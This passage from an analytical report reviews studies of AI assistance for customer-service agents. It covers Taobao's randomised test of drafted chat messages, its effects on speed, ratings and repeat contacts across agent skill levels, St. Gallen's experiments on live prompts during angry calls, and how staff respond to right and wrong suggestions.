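On average, across all days and channels, agents who had access to the tool reported a worse mood than those who did not. But agents who worked only in chat became happier once they had it. Agents who also worked on the phone or by email felt better on their chat days but worse on the others, when they had to work without the tool. Zhang and Narayandas argue that an ordinary day on the phone feels harder than it used to because agents now compare it with chat, which the tool has made easier. Their interviews with agents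 supported this explanation. A company that tests a tool in one channel and surveys only the staff there would miss the drop in mood elsewhere.

Mood improved most among agents with little experience. Without the tool, the average agent needed more than a year of experience to feel as happy as a brand-new agent with it. The researchers hope this will persuade more newcomers to stay, but unlike the economists who studied the software company, they did not measure how many agents left.

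Agents reported fewer bad days with the tool, but also fewer very good ones. With access, the odds that an agent reported a neutral or positive day instead of a negative one roughly doubled. But among positive days, the odds that an agent answered "very happy" rather than something milder fell by about 60%. In interviews, agents described solving a customer's problem as one of the rewards of the job. The researchers suspect that agents get less of that reward when they work by clicking on suggestions, because they are no longer sure whether they or the AI helped the customer. Agents may also have felt that the tool threatened their jobs, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

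## Suggested diagnoses and solutions in Taobao's customer chats

The researchers at the meal-delivery company knew how customers sounded at the end of a chat but not whether they had to write again. Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, recorded both ratings and repeat contacts when it tested an agent-assist system in early 2024. Agents with the tool identified problems faster and received slightly better ratings, but just as many customers contacted support again within three days. The best-rated agents seem to have done worse with the tool, although chance could explain much of this.

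Xiao Ni, Yiwei Wang and four colleagues, two of whom work for Alibaba, analyse the test in *Generative AI in Action*. The test covered 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average. From 23 January to 19 February, Alibaba gave the tool to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The data contain about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the test. In those weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 24 characteristics, such as ratings, speed and time in the job. A difference that appeared once the test began is therefore very likely due to the tool.

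The comparison shows only short-term effects because it ended on 20 February, when Alibaba gave the tool to all its agents. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that Taobao has since tried an autonomous AI system that deals with customers directly under human supervision.

### Two drafted messages at the start of the chat

Taobao's customers first talk to a chatbot, which looks up the order and proposes a solution from a fixed list. If that does not solve the problem, they can ask for a human agent. The agents in the test work for Taobao, not for individual sellers, and more than three-quarters of their chats concern refunds. A chat lasts just under eight minutes on average, and an agent handles two or three at once.

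When a chat reaches an agent, the tool drafts two short messages, one identifying the problem and the other proposing a solution. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a product that doesn't suit them. The first message explains that the seller has not yet approved the exchange, and the second asks whether the customer would like to speed it up. The tool uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of large language models, which the company trained further on past chats and orders. According to the Tuck School of Business, it analyses the customer's order and earlier conversations, so it can identify a likely problem before the customer has explained anything.

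These suggestions are proactive but help only with the opening of the chat. The agent can send them with one click, copy and edit them, or ignore them and write her own reply. Agents without the tool still had the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies and procedures.

Agents used the suggestions in 21.5% of chats, sending them unedited in 17.1% and editing them first in 4.4%. The average over agents' working days is higher, at 28.7%, because agents who handled fewer chats in a day used the tool in a larger share of them. About 18% of agents with access never used it, and 6% used it in every chat.

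As at the software company, use rose over time, here almost entirely because agents sent more suggestions unedited.

### Agents used mismatched suggestions almost as often

At the end of each chat, Taobao's agents record whether the problem was a refund, shipping fee, exchange, reshipment, repair or something else. The researchers used keywords to identify the type of problem in the tool's suggestions and compared it with the agents' records. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not. The fifth of agents with the best ratings before the test used 19.7% of matching suggestions and 15.5% of the others. The fifth with the worst ratings used 40.4% and 37.0%.

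Many mismatches were probably harmless. Counting them all as wrong suggestions would imply that agents could hardly tell good advice from bad. About a quarter of all suggestions were generic, such as "How may I help you?", and the researchers count these as mismatches unless it is the customer's first contact. The test also misses some errors, because a suggestion can identify a refund problem correctly and still propose the wrong remedy. Finally, the agent who chooses the category has already seen the tool's diagnosis and may have just accepted it.

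Five months after the test, Alibaba surveyed 834 agents, and 67% said they tend to follow suggestions at peak times or under a heavy workload, compared with 9% when work is light. Busy periods are also when agents have the least attention for checking a draft. In the test, though, agents who had previously handled more chats at once used the tool less, perhaps because they were more practised at writing their own replies. The survey included people from outside the test, since 19% of respondents had been in the job for more than two years.

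### Better ratings, but just as many repeat contacts

The table shows the effects of having access to the tool and of using it. The effect of use is the estimated change if an agent goes from using the tool in none of her chats to using it in all of them.

| Measure | Average before the test | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −8% | −28% |
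| Chat length | 475 seconds | −1% | −4% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 39% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The researchers report that using the tool reduced identification time by 32%, but they read the result of a logarithmic equation directly as a percentage. The exact conversion gives a reduction of 28%.

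Access to the tool saved about three seconds in identifying the problem and about six seconds over the whole chat. It could hardly have saved much more, because identifying the problem takes up less than a tenth of the chat. Agents spend much of the rest arranging the solution, which the tool does not help with.

The improvement in ratings is also small, equivalent to one customer in 95 giving five stars instead of one star. Only about 15% of chats received a rating, but access to the suggestions did not change how likely customers were to leave a rating, so the gain does not come from more satisfied customers filling in the survey.

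It is less clear that the gain in ratings came from using the suggestions. The researchers found no statistically significant effect among agents who had access but never used the tool, and concluded that the box of suggestions did not affect agents who ignored it. But these agents' ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, close to the 0.042 for everyone with access. The estimate for non-users is imprecise, so the rise may be due to chance. Or these agents may have read the suggestions and then written their own replies, which would count as no use. In that case, dividing the effect of access by the share of chats in which agents used the tool would overstate the effect of sending a suggestion. Identification time does not have this problem, since it did not fall among non-users.

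Repeat contact did not change, and the data are hard to reconcile with an effect of access larger than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also found no significant effect on returns within seven days. Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service*, an account of an earlier version of the research, reports that the tool improved both speed and quality. The claim about quality holds for customers' ratings but not for repeat contact.

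The most likely reason is that agents had no more authority than before. Taobao sets a decision path for each common problem, with fixed responses and solutions, and an agent often needs approval from the seller or another system. In the exchange example, an agent with the tool can offer sooner to speed up the exchange, but the seller still has to approve it. If the seller does nothing for three days, the customer will write again, however clear and polite the agent was. In many other cases, an agent without the tool would have found the same solution in the library a few seconds later.

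Customers can also contact support again when the agent has done nothing wrong. Almost four in ten did so, and some were probably asking about a refund or exchange that was still on its way. The tool could not prevent those repeat contacts unless it made the seller, the courier or the payment faster. Similarly, agents at the meal company could explain a wrong delivery but not correct it.

### Agents wrote more, and customers had less to explain

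The suggestions changed whether the agent or the customer sent more messages. The researchers divided each chat into three stages. The agent first identifies the problem and proposes a solution, then carries out the standard procedure, and finally checks that the customer has what they need. The researchers then counted how many messages the agent sent for each message from the customer.

If an agent used the tool in all her chats, this ratio would rise by an estimated 0.32 in the opening and 0.10 in the final stage. It would hardly change in the middle, where agents follow the same procedure with or without the tool. Over the whole chat, she would send about 1.2 more messages, on top of an average of about 12, and spend roughly 7% less time replying.

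Customers uploaded an estimated 11% fewer pictures, again on the assumption that the agent always used the tool. Customers normally send pictures to show what is wrong, so they probably needed fewer when the agent's first message already described the problem and they only had to confirm it. Their messages also became shorter and used a narrower range of words. For customers of the lowest-rated agents, the estimated reduction was larger, at 1.6 messages per chat.

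These savings may explain why ratings improved even though repeat contacts did not fall. Whatever the seller later decides, customers have a better experience when they don't have to explain their problem again after a chatbot has failed to help.

The researchers also found that agents' messages became longer, more varied and richer in nouns, verbs and adjectives, which they interpret as greater mental effort. But the measured text includes the tool's drafts, most of which agents sent unedited, so the language could improve without more effort from the agent. Agents' typing time is better evidence, and it stayed about the same. It is still a rough measure, because Taobao measures it as the time the cursor is in the message box.

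### Large gains at the bottom and losses at the top

To see whose work changed most, the researchers divided agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the test. The table gives the estimated effects of using the tool in every chat.

| Rating before the test | Chats with use | Time to identify the problem | Chat length | Rating | Repeat contact within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
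| Lowest fifth | 39% | −15% | −14% | +2.14 | 0.0 points |
| Second fifth | 25% | −30% | −5%* | +0.64 | −0.3 points* |
| Middle fifth | 22% | −37% | −9% | +0.32 | −0.7 points* |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | −31% | +1%* | −0.13* | −1.7 points* |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −17% | +6%* | −1.51 | +4.1 points |

\* too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for repeat contact in the lowest fifth is zero after rounding.

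Agents in all five groups identified problems faster, but only those in the lowest and middle fifths clearly had shorter chats. Ratings rose most for agents whose ratings were lowest at the start. In the highest fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. The types of problem stayed much the same within each fifth, so a sudden shift in the kinds of request does not explain the pattern.

The rating figures are too high for actual conditions because they are for use of the tool in every chat, and no group came close to that. The highest fifth used it in 18% of chats, which implies a decline of about 0.27 points (1.51 × 0.18). The same calculation gives a gain of about 0.84 points for the lowest fifth. At the actual rate of use, repeat contacts in the highest fifth rose by about 0.7 percentage points, or seven per 1,000 chats.

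The estimates for full use, where an agent sends a suggested opening in every chat, give strange results if taken literally. The lowest fifth of agents had an average rating of 2.18 before the test, so a gain of 2.14 would take them to 4.32. The highest fifth would fall from 4.01 to about 2.5. The worst agents would then have better ratings than the best agents had before the test. In reality, the order of the five groups did not change during the test.

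The estimated decline is also smaller when the researchers average outcomes by hour instead of by day. The effect on the highest fifth's ratings shrinks from −1.51 to −1.08, but remains statistically significant.

### Did the best agents leave customers waiting?

The researchers attribute the decline to interrupted work. They suggest that the tool gave the best agents some spare attention, which they used to check suggestions and switch between chats. Customers who waited longer lost patience or left, and some soon contacted Taobao again.

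To measure this, the researchers looked at the order of each agent's messages. If an agent messages one customer and then another, they count the time until the agent returns to the first as time away. In their example, an agent asks a customer whether to follow up on a refund and then turns to another chat. The customer answers "Yes, please" half a minute later but waits another three and a half minutes for the agent to come back. The agent is away for five minutes of this nine-minute chat. In the actual data, the average is about three minutes away in a chat of just under eight.

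Using the tool in every chat would increase time away by an estimated 30% for the highest fifth of agents and reduce it by an estimated 27% for the lowest fifth. The rise in repeat contacts among the best agents' customers came almost entirely within ten minutes of the chat, with an estimated increase of 3.5 percentage points at full use. Repeat contacts between ten minutes and three days hardly changed.

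The quick returns are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. A customer who comes back within ten minutes has probably not had time to find out that a refund failed to arrive. More likely, the conversation broke off or the customer gave up waiting. But a customer who notices at once that an answer is wrong may also come back quickly.

Other steps in the explanation have less support. The highest fifth's replies slowed by an estimated 7%, but this change is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their customers' replies slowed by about 10%, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The difference between the highest and lowest fifths in three-day repeat contacts is also significant only at the 10% level.

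Agents may spend more time away because customers are slow, rather than the other way around. If a customer takes two minutes to find an order number, a sensible agent answers someone else while waiting. Agents can also do this while a seller considers a request. Time away harms customers only if they are ready to continue and have to wait for the agent.

The evidence that top agents spent more time checking suggestions is also weak. They took an average of 6.4 seconds to decide what to do with a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for agents in the lowest fifth, and the researchers found no significant difference after adjusting for other factors. The numbers of mouse clicks were also similar. The survey does not settle the matter, because none of its listed questions is about whether agents check suggestions. The closest evidence it provides is that about half of the 35 high-ranked agents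 who wrote comments raised concerns about accuracy.

### Over-reliance remains possible

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had suggested that over-reliance might explain the slight fall in quality among the software company's best agents. The researchers at Taobao reject this explanation for their own case because the highest fifth of agents used the tool least, and high-ranked agents in the survey were somewhat more sceptical of it. They also found that the language of agents' messages improved by about the same amount in all five groups.

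Low use makes widespread over-reliance less likely but does not rule it out, because an agent who follows only 18 suggestions in 100 can still choose the wrong ones. In the comparison of problem types, the highest fifth used mismatched suggestions almost as often as matching ones. But many of those mismatches were harmless, so this is not evidence that over-reliance caused the decline.

The researchers' measures of language cannot detect false statements, the errors that matter most. Suppose an agent tells a customer that the seller has approved an exchange when the request is still pending. The message may score well on every measure because it is long, varied and full of nouns, but the customer will still have to contact customer service again. The researchers compared only the type of problem and did not check whether each suggestion was correct.

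### The missing comparison for the best agents

Both explanations assume that the tool really made the best agents worse. The most direct way to find out would be to compare top-rated agents who had the tool with top-rated agents who did not. The random assignment makes this possible, because each fifth contains agents from both groups. The published equations, however, use a different comparison. In simplified form, they are:

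rating = agent's usual level + day effect + (effect for the agent's fifth × share of chats with use) + error

The researchers use the random assignment to predict the share of chats in which agents use the tool, because keen agents may differ from reluctant ones. The day effect removes changes that affect all agents alike, such as a difficult week, but not changes that affect only one fifth of agents, such as the best or worst. Removing those would require a separate before-and-after change for each fifth, which neither the equations nor the results tables include. Agents without the tool therefore show only how ratings changed on average, not within each fifth.

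This matters because the researchers sorted agents into fifths by their ratings in the same four weeks they used as the starting point. As at the software company, some of the top agents had probably been lucky in those weeks and some of the bottom agents unlucky, so even without a tool, the ratings of the highest fifth would tend to fall and those of the lowest fifth would tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

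The published averages show how closely the estimates follow agents' own before-and-after changes. Among agents with access, the average rating rose by 0.11 points, of which about 0.04 was the effect of access. The remaining 0.07 is roughly the change everyone experienced. The table subtracts this 0.07 from the change for each fifth of agents and compares the result with the estimated effect at the actual rate of use.

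| Rating before the test | Change in rating among agents with access | Same change minus 0.07 | Estimated effect at actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.80 | +0.73 | +0.84 |
| Second fifth | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Middle fifth | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.27 |

The last two columns are close in every row. This fits the reading of the equations in which almost everything that changed for a particular fifth of agents is counted as an effect of the tool. The match alone does not prove that luck played a part, because the columns would also agree if top agents' ratings without the tool had stayed in line with the average.

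A rough calculation suggests that luck produced about a fifth of the variation between agents' average ratings. Agents had about 40 ratings each in the four weeks before the test, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8, so an agent's average has a typical random error of about 0.28 points (1.8 ÷ √40). The averages of the five groups have a standard deviation of about 0.63. The ratio of the squares of these two figures gives luck's share of the variation (0.28² ÷ 0.63² ≈ 0.20). Each group's average should then move about a fifth of the way back towards the overall average of 3.2.

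That means the highest fifth, which started 0.8 points above the average, would fall by about 0.16 even if the tool had no effect. This is roughly two-thirds of the 0.23 in the table. The lowest fifth would rise by about 0.20, a little over a quarter of its gain. The real figures could be higher, because agents with fewer ratings have less reliable averages and are more likely to end up in an extreme group by chance.

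The lowest fifth may also have improved through ordinary practice. These agents had been in the job for only a few months, and new agents at the software company kept improving for eight to ten months without the tool. If the newest agents at Taobao also had the lowest ratings, they would have been catching up anyway. Even so, luck and practice would need to have very large effects to explain the whole gain of 0.73, and newer or weaker agents also benefited most at the other two companies.

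The researchers write that their results hold if they group agents by another measure, such as speed. This would help answer the objection about ratings, because a fast agent has not necessarily had a lucky month of ratings. But they do not publish those figures, and the comparison would still need agents from the same fifth who had no access.

Luck is less likely to explain the results on attention, because the researchers did not choose the best agents by how long they stayed away from a chat. Other changes among those agents could still explain them. The reported averages imply that agents handled about 2.5 simultaneous chats before the test and about 3.0 during it. If the best agents took on more of the extra chats, they would have spent longer away from each customer with or without the tool. The equations adjust for the number of simultaneous chats on the previous day, which only partly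 solves this problem.

This does not undermine the average effects on speed, ratings and repeat contact, because those compare all agents with access to all agents without it, and luck before the test affected both groups alike. But it weakens the case for treating the best agents differently. The researchers recommend giving the tool to weaker agents first and perhaps redeploying top agents to train the AI. Starting with weaker agents would do little harm if the estimates are wrong, but redeploying top agents would take those with the highest ratings away from customers.

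Alibaba could use data it already has to check whether the tool harmed top agents. Among agents with access to the tool, the top fifth's average rating fell from 4.01 to 3.85. If the top fifth of agents without access fell by the same amount, the tool did not lower the best agents' ratings.

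## Prompts on screen during phone calls with angry customers

Researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland measured how hard agents had to concentrate during phone calls, in which prompts appear while the customer is talking. None of the three companies in the chat studies measured this. In the St. Gallen experiments, prompts helped people deal with an angry caller but made no reliable difference with a friendly one. But several working agents who tried such a system said they could hardly read the prompts when the caller was angry.

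The University of St. Gallen's *Helping Agents Handle Challenging Calls in Contact Centers* (2026), by Marc Grau and three colleagues, covers a field study with agents, an online experiment and a laboratory experiment. Spitch, the Swiss company that sells the system the agents tried, publishes the report on its website.

A caller keeps talking while the agent reads a prompt. At ordinary reading and speaking speeds, a 20-word prompt takes about five seconds to read, and in that time the caller says about twelve words, which may include the contract number. In a chat, the customer's words stay on the screen, so the agent can read a suggested draft before answering.

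### Twelve agents and two actors

The twelve agents worked for either a bank or a health insurer. The newest had been with her company for about six months, and the most experienced had spent 28 years in customer service jobs. Each took two calls in the software she normally used at work, one from an actor playing a friendly customer and one from an actor playing an angry customer. The researchers wrote scripts to suit each company and avoided routine requests that agents could have handled without thinking.

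During each call, Spitch's system automatically displayed suggestions from a knowledge base tailored to the company. Agents could still use their usual tools. After the second call, the researchers interviewed each agent for 20 to 40 minutes.

Using actors let the researchers give every agent an angry caller at a planned time. The agents knew the callers were actors but still described feeling under pressure and nearly losing control of the conversation. Real customers may be angrier or less predictable, and a single session can't show whether agents would get better at using the prompts after a few weeks.

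The researchers say they varied both the caller's tone and the AI in all three studies, but they describe no calls without AI in the field study. The interviews therefore show how agents experienced the prompts with each caller, but not whether the agents would have done better without them.

### Two experiments with prompts on or off

In the online experiment, 103 people handled a scripted service case, with a friendly or an angry customer and with or without prompts. In the laboratory experiment, 91 people handled the same case, but the customer was always angry. The researchers do not describe the participants in either experiment as service agents.

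The laboratory experiment measured pupil size, which increases when people think hard, and how well skin conducts electricity, which increases when people sweat under stress. The table shows how both measurements changed when prompts appeared.

| Measure | Angry caller | Friendly caller |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Better in both experiments | No reliable difference online |
| Self-rated cognitive load | Lower online | No reliable difference online |
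| Self-rated anxiety | Lower online | No reliable difference online |
| Pupil size | Smaller in the laboratory | Not tested |
| Skin conductance | Lower in the laboratory | Not tested |
| Call length | Shorter in the laboratory | Not tested |

The researchers' summary is too broad. They claim that prompts made no reliable difference on any measure in friendly calls, but three of the six measures come only from the laboratory, where no callers were friendly.

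The report gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Calls with prompts may have been ten seconds or two minutes shorter, and the difference in performance may have been too small for a customer to notice.

The claim that prompts help only with angry callers is also hard to judge without the numbers. If each of the 103 people took part in just one of the four conditions, each group had about 26 people. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit in friendly calls.

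To show that prompts help more with angry callers than with friendly ones, the researchers would need to test the difference between the two effects directly, and they report no such test. A statistically significant effect with angry callers alone would not be enough. For example, if prompts raised the performance score by 8 points with angry callers and by 5 points with friendly ones, each with a margin of error of 7 points, only the first effect would be significant. But the difference between them would be 3 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so that difference would not be significant.

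No academic paper with the full figures appears to be public. Two of the four researchers wrote a short conference paper, *Real-Time Guidance Design* (Grau and Blohm, 2025), about a web application for proactive guidance. They developed it in three rounds and interviewed people who work in customer service to evaluate it. They already argued in that paper that tools which wait for agents to ask a question add to the load they are supposed to reduce. Researchers often test ideas they believe in, but readers then need the full figures to check the conclusions.

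The Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse supported the work, and the researchers say they were responsible for its design, analysis and interpretation. Spitch is less cautious than the researchers, claiming on its website that the field study "confirms what Spitch Agent Assist was built to do", which is to help agents perform better under pressure. Twelve interviews without a comparison group cannot confirm that. The experiments are better evidence, but it is unclear from the report whether they used Spitch's product.

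### How prompts could help an agent stay calm

An agent with an angry caller has to find the answer, follow what the caller is saying and keep her voice under control. All three tasks use working memory, the limited capacity to keep information in mind and use it. If the software finds the facts, the agent has more working memory left for staying composed. Some researchers call this effect a "cognitive buffer".

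Independent research supports the first part of this explanation. *When customers exhibit verbal aggression, employees pay cognitive costs* reports four experiments on how customer aggression affects thinking. In the first, people remembered less of what customers had asked for when the customers were verbally aggressive. In the second, aggression impaired the working memory of employees at a mobile phone company. Help with facts could therefore matter more in angry calls, when agents find it hardest to keep track of them.

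The evidence for how the prompts worked is weaker. In a statistical analysis of the online experiment, lower cognitive load accounted for part of the improvement in performance and all of the drop in anxiety. But the researchers measured load with the NASA Task Load Index, which normally asks people how stressed they felt and how well they think they did, as well as how hard they had to think. If the researchers used all its questions, the load score already included some of the anxiety and performance it was meant to explain.

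The laboratory measurements do not rely on self-reports, but they have other weaknesses. Pupils also widen with emotion and shrink in bright light, so a bright panel of text could make them smaller without making the work easier. The researchers do not say whether they adjusted for this. Participants may also have been less stressed simply because they could answer an angry caller sooner and end the call. None of the listed measures captures how composed participants sounded, so the experiments are better evidence that prompts reduced strain than that people used the freed memory to control their tone.

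Some of the agents' comments do fit the idea of a buffer. One said she was more confident when she could rely on the system for the facts, and that this also helped her regulate her emotions. Another said a prompt could help her recover when she had "a little blackout" during a difficult call. A third wanted plenty of information ready because it satisfies customers who are getting nasty.

Most agents wanted the AI to help with facts and leave the emotional side to them, although a few were open to emotional support. *Half human, half machine* (2020) describes the opposite approach, in which software recognises customers' emotions so that employees can respond to them better. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues interviewed 13 phone agents at a power company in southern China, where software labels the caller's mood. Most ignored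 the labels, saying they could easily hear how a customer felt. One complained that the software judged only by volume and mistook normal speech for a bad attitude.

### When agents could not read and listen

Several agents in St. Gallen's field study said they could not use the prompts properly when the caller was angry. One had "no time at all to read the text" while listening to the customer. Another could skim the bullet points during the friendly call but could barely keep up with them during the angry one.

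That second agent took the angry call first, so she may have found the prompts easier in the next call partly because she had got used to them. The researchers do not report whether half the agents started with the friendly caller, which would have balanced out the effect of practice. But several agents described the same difficulty, and research on interruptions makes it plausible.

In *Huh, what did they say again?* (Hensen, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 72 psychology students listened to lists of 15 words, one every four seconds. After five or ten words, the list stopped for a minute while the students did a task on a screen. In the easy version, they pressed two keys in turn to follow a moving square. In the demanding version, they reported the direction that a word or arrow indicated while ignoring its position. The students then heard the rest of the list, counted backwards for 30 seconds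 and recalled as many words as they could.

Students remembered 45.3% of the words after the easy task and 42.1% after the demanding one, a difference of half a word per list. They also remembered less when the interruption came after ten words instead of five, probably because they had more to keep in mind during the task. Trying to remember words also slowed their responses on the screen task, to 645 milliseconds from 590 when they did the task alone. An agent who is trying to remember a caller's account may likewise be slower to decide whether a prompt is useful.

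The words stopped during the interruption, so the students never had to read and listen at the same time and had a chance to hear every word. A caller normally keeps talking, so an agent could miss information while reading a prompt. But the experiment had no uninterrupted lists for comparison, and a prompt that answers the caller's question is very different from an unrelated task.

Text on the screen can also make listening easier. The agents in China valued a live transcript of the call because they could scroll back to an address or number that the customer had said too quickly. One agent could speak but not hear after his headset failed, and he continued the call by reading the transcript. Qin and colleagues also heard that some transcripts stopped 10 or 15 minutes into a half-hour call and that transcription failed with strong accents. Some of these researchers work for the power company,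 and all 13 agents work in one regional centre.

A transcript takes less of an agent's attention than a proactive suggestion, because she can choose when to look at it and usually knows which detail she needs. The Chinese agents also described redundant text, such as several versions of a reply, as a burden that was particularly frustrating under stress.

### Repeated prompts and ignored feeds

Repetition was one of the most common complaints in the field study. When the same suggestion kept appearing, agents stopped reading the feed, or wasted attention checking whether it contained anything new. They wanted a way to dismiss suggestions they had already seen. They also preferred a small cue they could click to expand, and one agent wanted "just one and a half bullet points". But they did not want to have to type questions to get suggestions, because typing a good question is difficult while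 a customer is shouting.

Medicine has better data on repeated prompts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers almost 1.3 million reminders that patient-record software sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. About a quarter were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year.

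Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. A clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit, or about 16% if the share of repeats rose by ten points. The number of patients clinicians saw made no clear difference.

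The study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and more urgent things to do, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' illnesses. Some of the ignored repeats were probably unnecessary, so a lower acceptance rate does not always mean worse care. Acceptance of new kinds of reminder did not decline steadily over the following months, so clinicians apparently didn't just get tired of reminders in general. This makes it more plausible that removing repeats would help.

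In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismiss alerts that come at the wrong moment, such as when they have just opened a patient's record for another reason. They valued alerts that saved them from having to remember something, and one staff member suggested a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests are back.

However, short, relevant alerts do not always improve what people do on the phone. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomised trial with 5,242 emergency calls. A program analysed the calls and could alert the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. It recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did on their own, but the alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. The dispatchers may have missed the alerts, doubted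 them or already reached the same conclusion. Emergency calls differ from complaints about an insurance bill, but both require the person on the phone to act on a prompt while somebody upset is talking.

### Errors that new staff might read aloud

The two newest agents in the field study were the most enthusiastic about the prompts. One said that the first few nasty calls were worse than later ones, and that help is most useful when everything is still new. This fits the results from chat, where new agents also gained most.

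A senior agent warned that beginners might repeat whatever appears on the screen. An experienced agent often notices when a prompt conflicts with the company's rules, but a beginner may not know the rules well enough to notice. Agents also have less time to check a prompt on a call than in a chat, where they can correct a draft before sending it. On the phone, the customer hears a mistake as soon as the agent reads it out.

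The agent was describing a risk that the researchers had not measured. They do not report giving participants wrong prompts in any of the three studies, so the improvement in the experiments shows only that people benefited from the prompts they received. If those prompts were all correct, someone who read every one aloud would have performed very well.

### Why prompts can help even when agents struggle to read them

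The experiments and the interviews made different comparisons. The experiments compared an angry call with prompts to an angry call without them. The agents compared an angry call with a friendly one, and had prompts in both. Suppose we could score mental effort from 0 to 100:

| | Friendly caller | Angry caller |
|---|---|---|
| Without prompts | 40 | 80 |
| With prompts | 40 | 70 |

In this invented example, prompts reduce effort in angry calls by 10 points, from 80 to 70. But an agent who has prompts in both calls finds that her effort rises from 40 in the other call to 70 in the angry one, and she will remember struggling to read them during the angry call. She never takes the same angry call without prompts. She can compare it with difficult calls from her ordinary work, but those involved other customers and problems.

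Experience could also explain the difference. Participants who did not know the company's rules would have had to look up nearly everything, so a prompt could save them a lot of work. An agent with 20 years in the job may already know the answer and gain nothing from reading it. Prompts could therefore help the people in the experiments but distract many of the agents in the field study.

The prompts may also have differed between the experiments and the field study. All participants in the experiments handled the same scripted case, so the researchers could prepare prompts that fitted it well. In the field study, the system had to search for information while agents and actors improvised, and it sometimes repeated itself. Agents might need less working memory when they get a few well-chosen facts, but more when they have to follow a long feed.

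Average pupil size can also miss brief overload. *The pupil response is sensitive to divided attention during speech processing* links pupil size to how people divide their attention while listening. If reading prompts had put a heavy strain on participants throughout the call, their pupils should have been larger, not smaller. But a prompt could make a call much harder for five seconds and then save a minute of searching. Average pupil size would then fall even if the participant missed something the caller said during those five seconds.

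The researchers recommend turning on the system only for difficult calls or when a voice signal shows pressure. The online experiment supports this, but in the interviews some agents said the prompts were more useful in friendly calls. Using the agent's own voice as the signal would also raise legal questions about monitoring workers' emotions. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI assistance in written financial work, recommends almost the opposite, that a system should demand less of people when it detects that they are overloaded. The two recommendations are compatible only if the system shows a very short cue during difficult moments. The agents asked for something like this, but neither St. Gallen experiment is reported to have tested prompts of different lengths.

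Spitch now also recommends restraint. Its *Agent Assist Whitepaper* (2026), published two months after the university's report, states that a few reliable recommendations at the right moment are more useful than as many as possible. The interviews make this plausible, but it would need to be tested separately.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Such a test would need working agents, both new and experienced, to take comparable angry calls with no prompts, a short cue or a full feed of text. If reading is the problem, agents should do worse with the full feed than with the short cue, and perhaps worse than with no prompts. If experience matters more, even the short cue should help new agents much more than experienced ones.

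The researchers would also have to measure what agents miss. The caller could mention a detail, such as a changed address, just as a prompt appears, and the researchers could check whether the agent uses it later in the call. An eye-tracking camera would show whether the agent was reading the prompt when the caller mentioned the detail. It could also measure pupil size in the seconds after each prompt, instead of averaging it over the whole call. Voice recordings would show whether prompts help agents sound calmer.

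The results that matter most to customers and employers come after the call. The University of St. Gallen researchers leave it to companies to track whether the first call solves the problem and whether customers are satisfied. One agent in their field study said that angry callers know she is only "the front line" and cannot change the situation. If she is right, prompts may make the call easier for her without preventing another angry call.

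A larger trial may answer some of these questions. According to its public registry entry, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* randomly assigned sales and support employees at a large technology company to receive a set of AI tools, including assistants that listen to live calls. The planned outcomes include customer satisfaction, staff departures and what employees learn. But because employees receive several tools at once, the trial may not show how much of any change comes from prompts during calls.

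## What staff do when the advice is right and when it is wrong

A tool can improve an agent's average results and still make her do worse when its suggestion is wrong. The field studies could not separate these two effects, because nobody recorded whether each suggestion was correct. In an experiment, researchers can decide beforehand which suggestions will be right and see how people respond to them.

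Suppose an agent would get 70 of 100 customer questions right on her own. A tool suggests an answer to each question, and 80 of its suggestions are right. For simplicity, assume that without the tool she would get 70% right in both groups, which is 56 of the 80 questions where the tool is right and 14 of the 20 where it is wrong.

| | Suggestion right (80 questions) | Suggestion wrong (20 questions) | Total right |
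|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Agent with the tool | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Every suggestion sent unread | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The agent gives 14 more right answers with the tool, and she also does better than the tool would on its own. A manager who looked only at the total would miss that her right answers fall from 14 to 8 on the 20 questions with a wrong suggestion. At least six customers therefore get a wrong answer because she had the tool. She also gives four wrong answers when the tool suggests the right one.

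The total depends on how often the tool is right. If p is the share of right suggestions, and the agent reacts to right and wrong suggestions as she does in the table, then:

accuracy with the tool = 95% × p + 40% × (1 − p)

This equals her own 70% when p is about 55%. She would therefore do as well with a tool that is wrong in 45 cases out of 100 as she does alone, although many more customers would then lose out.

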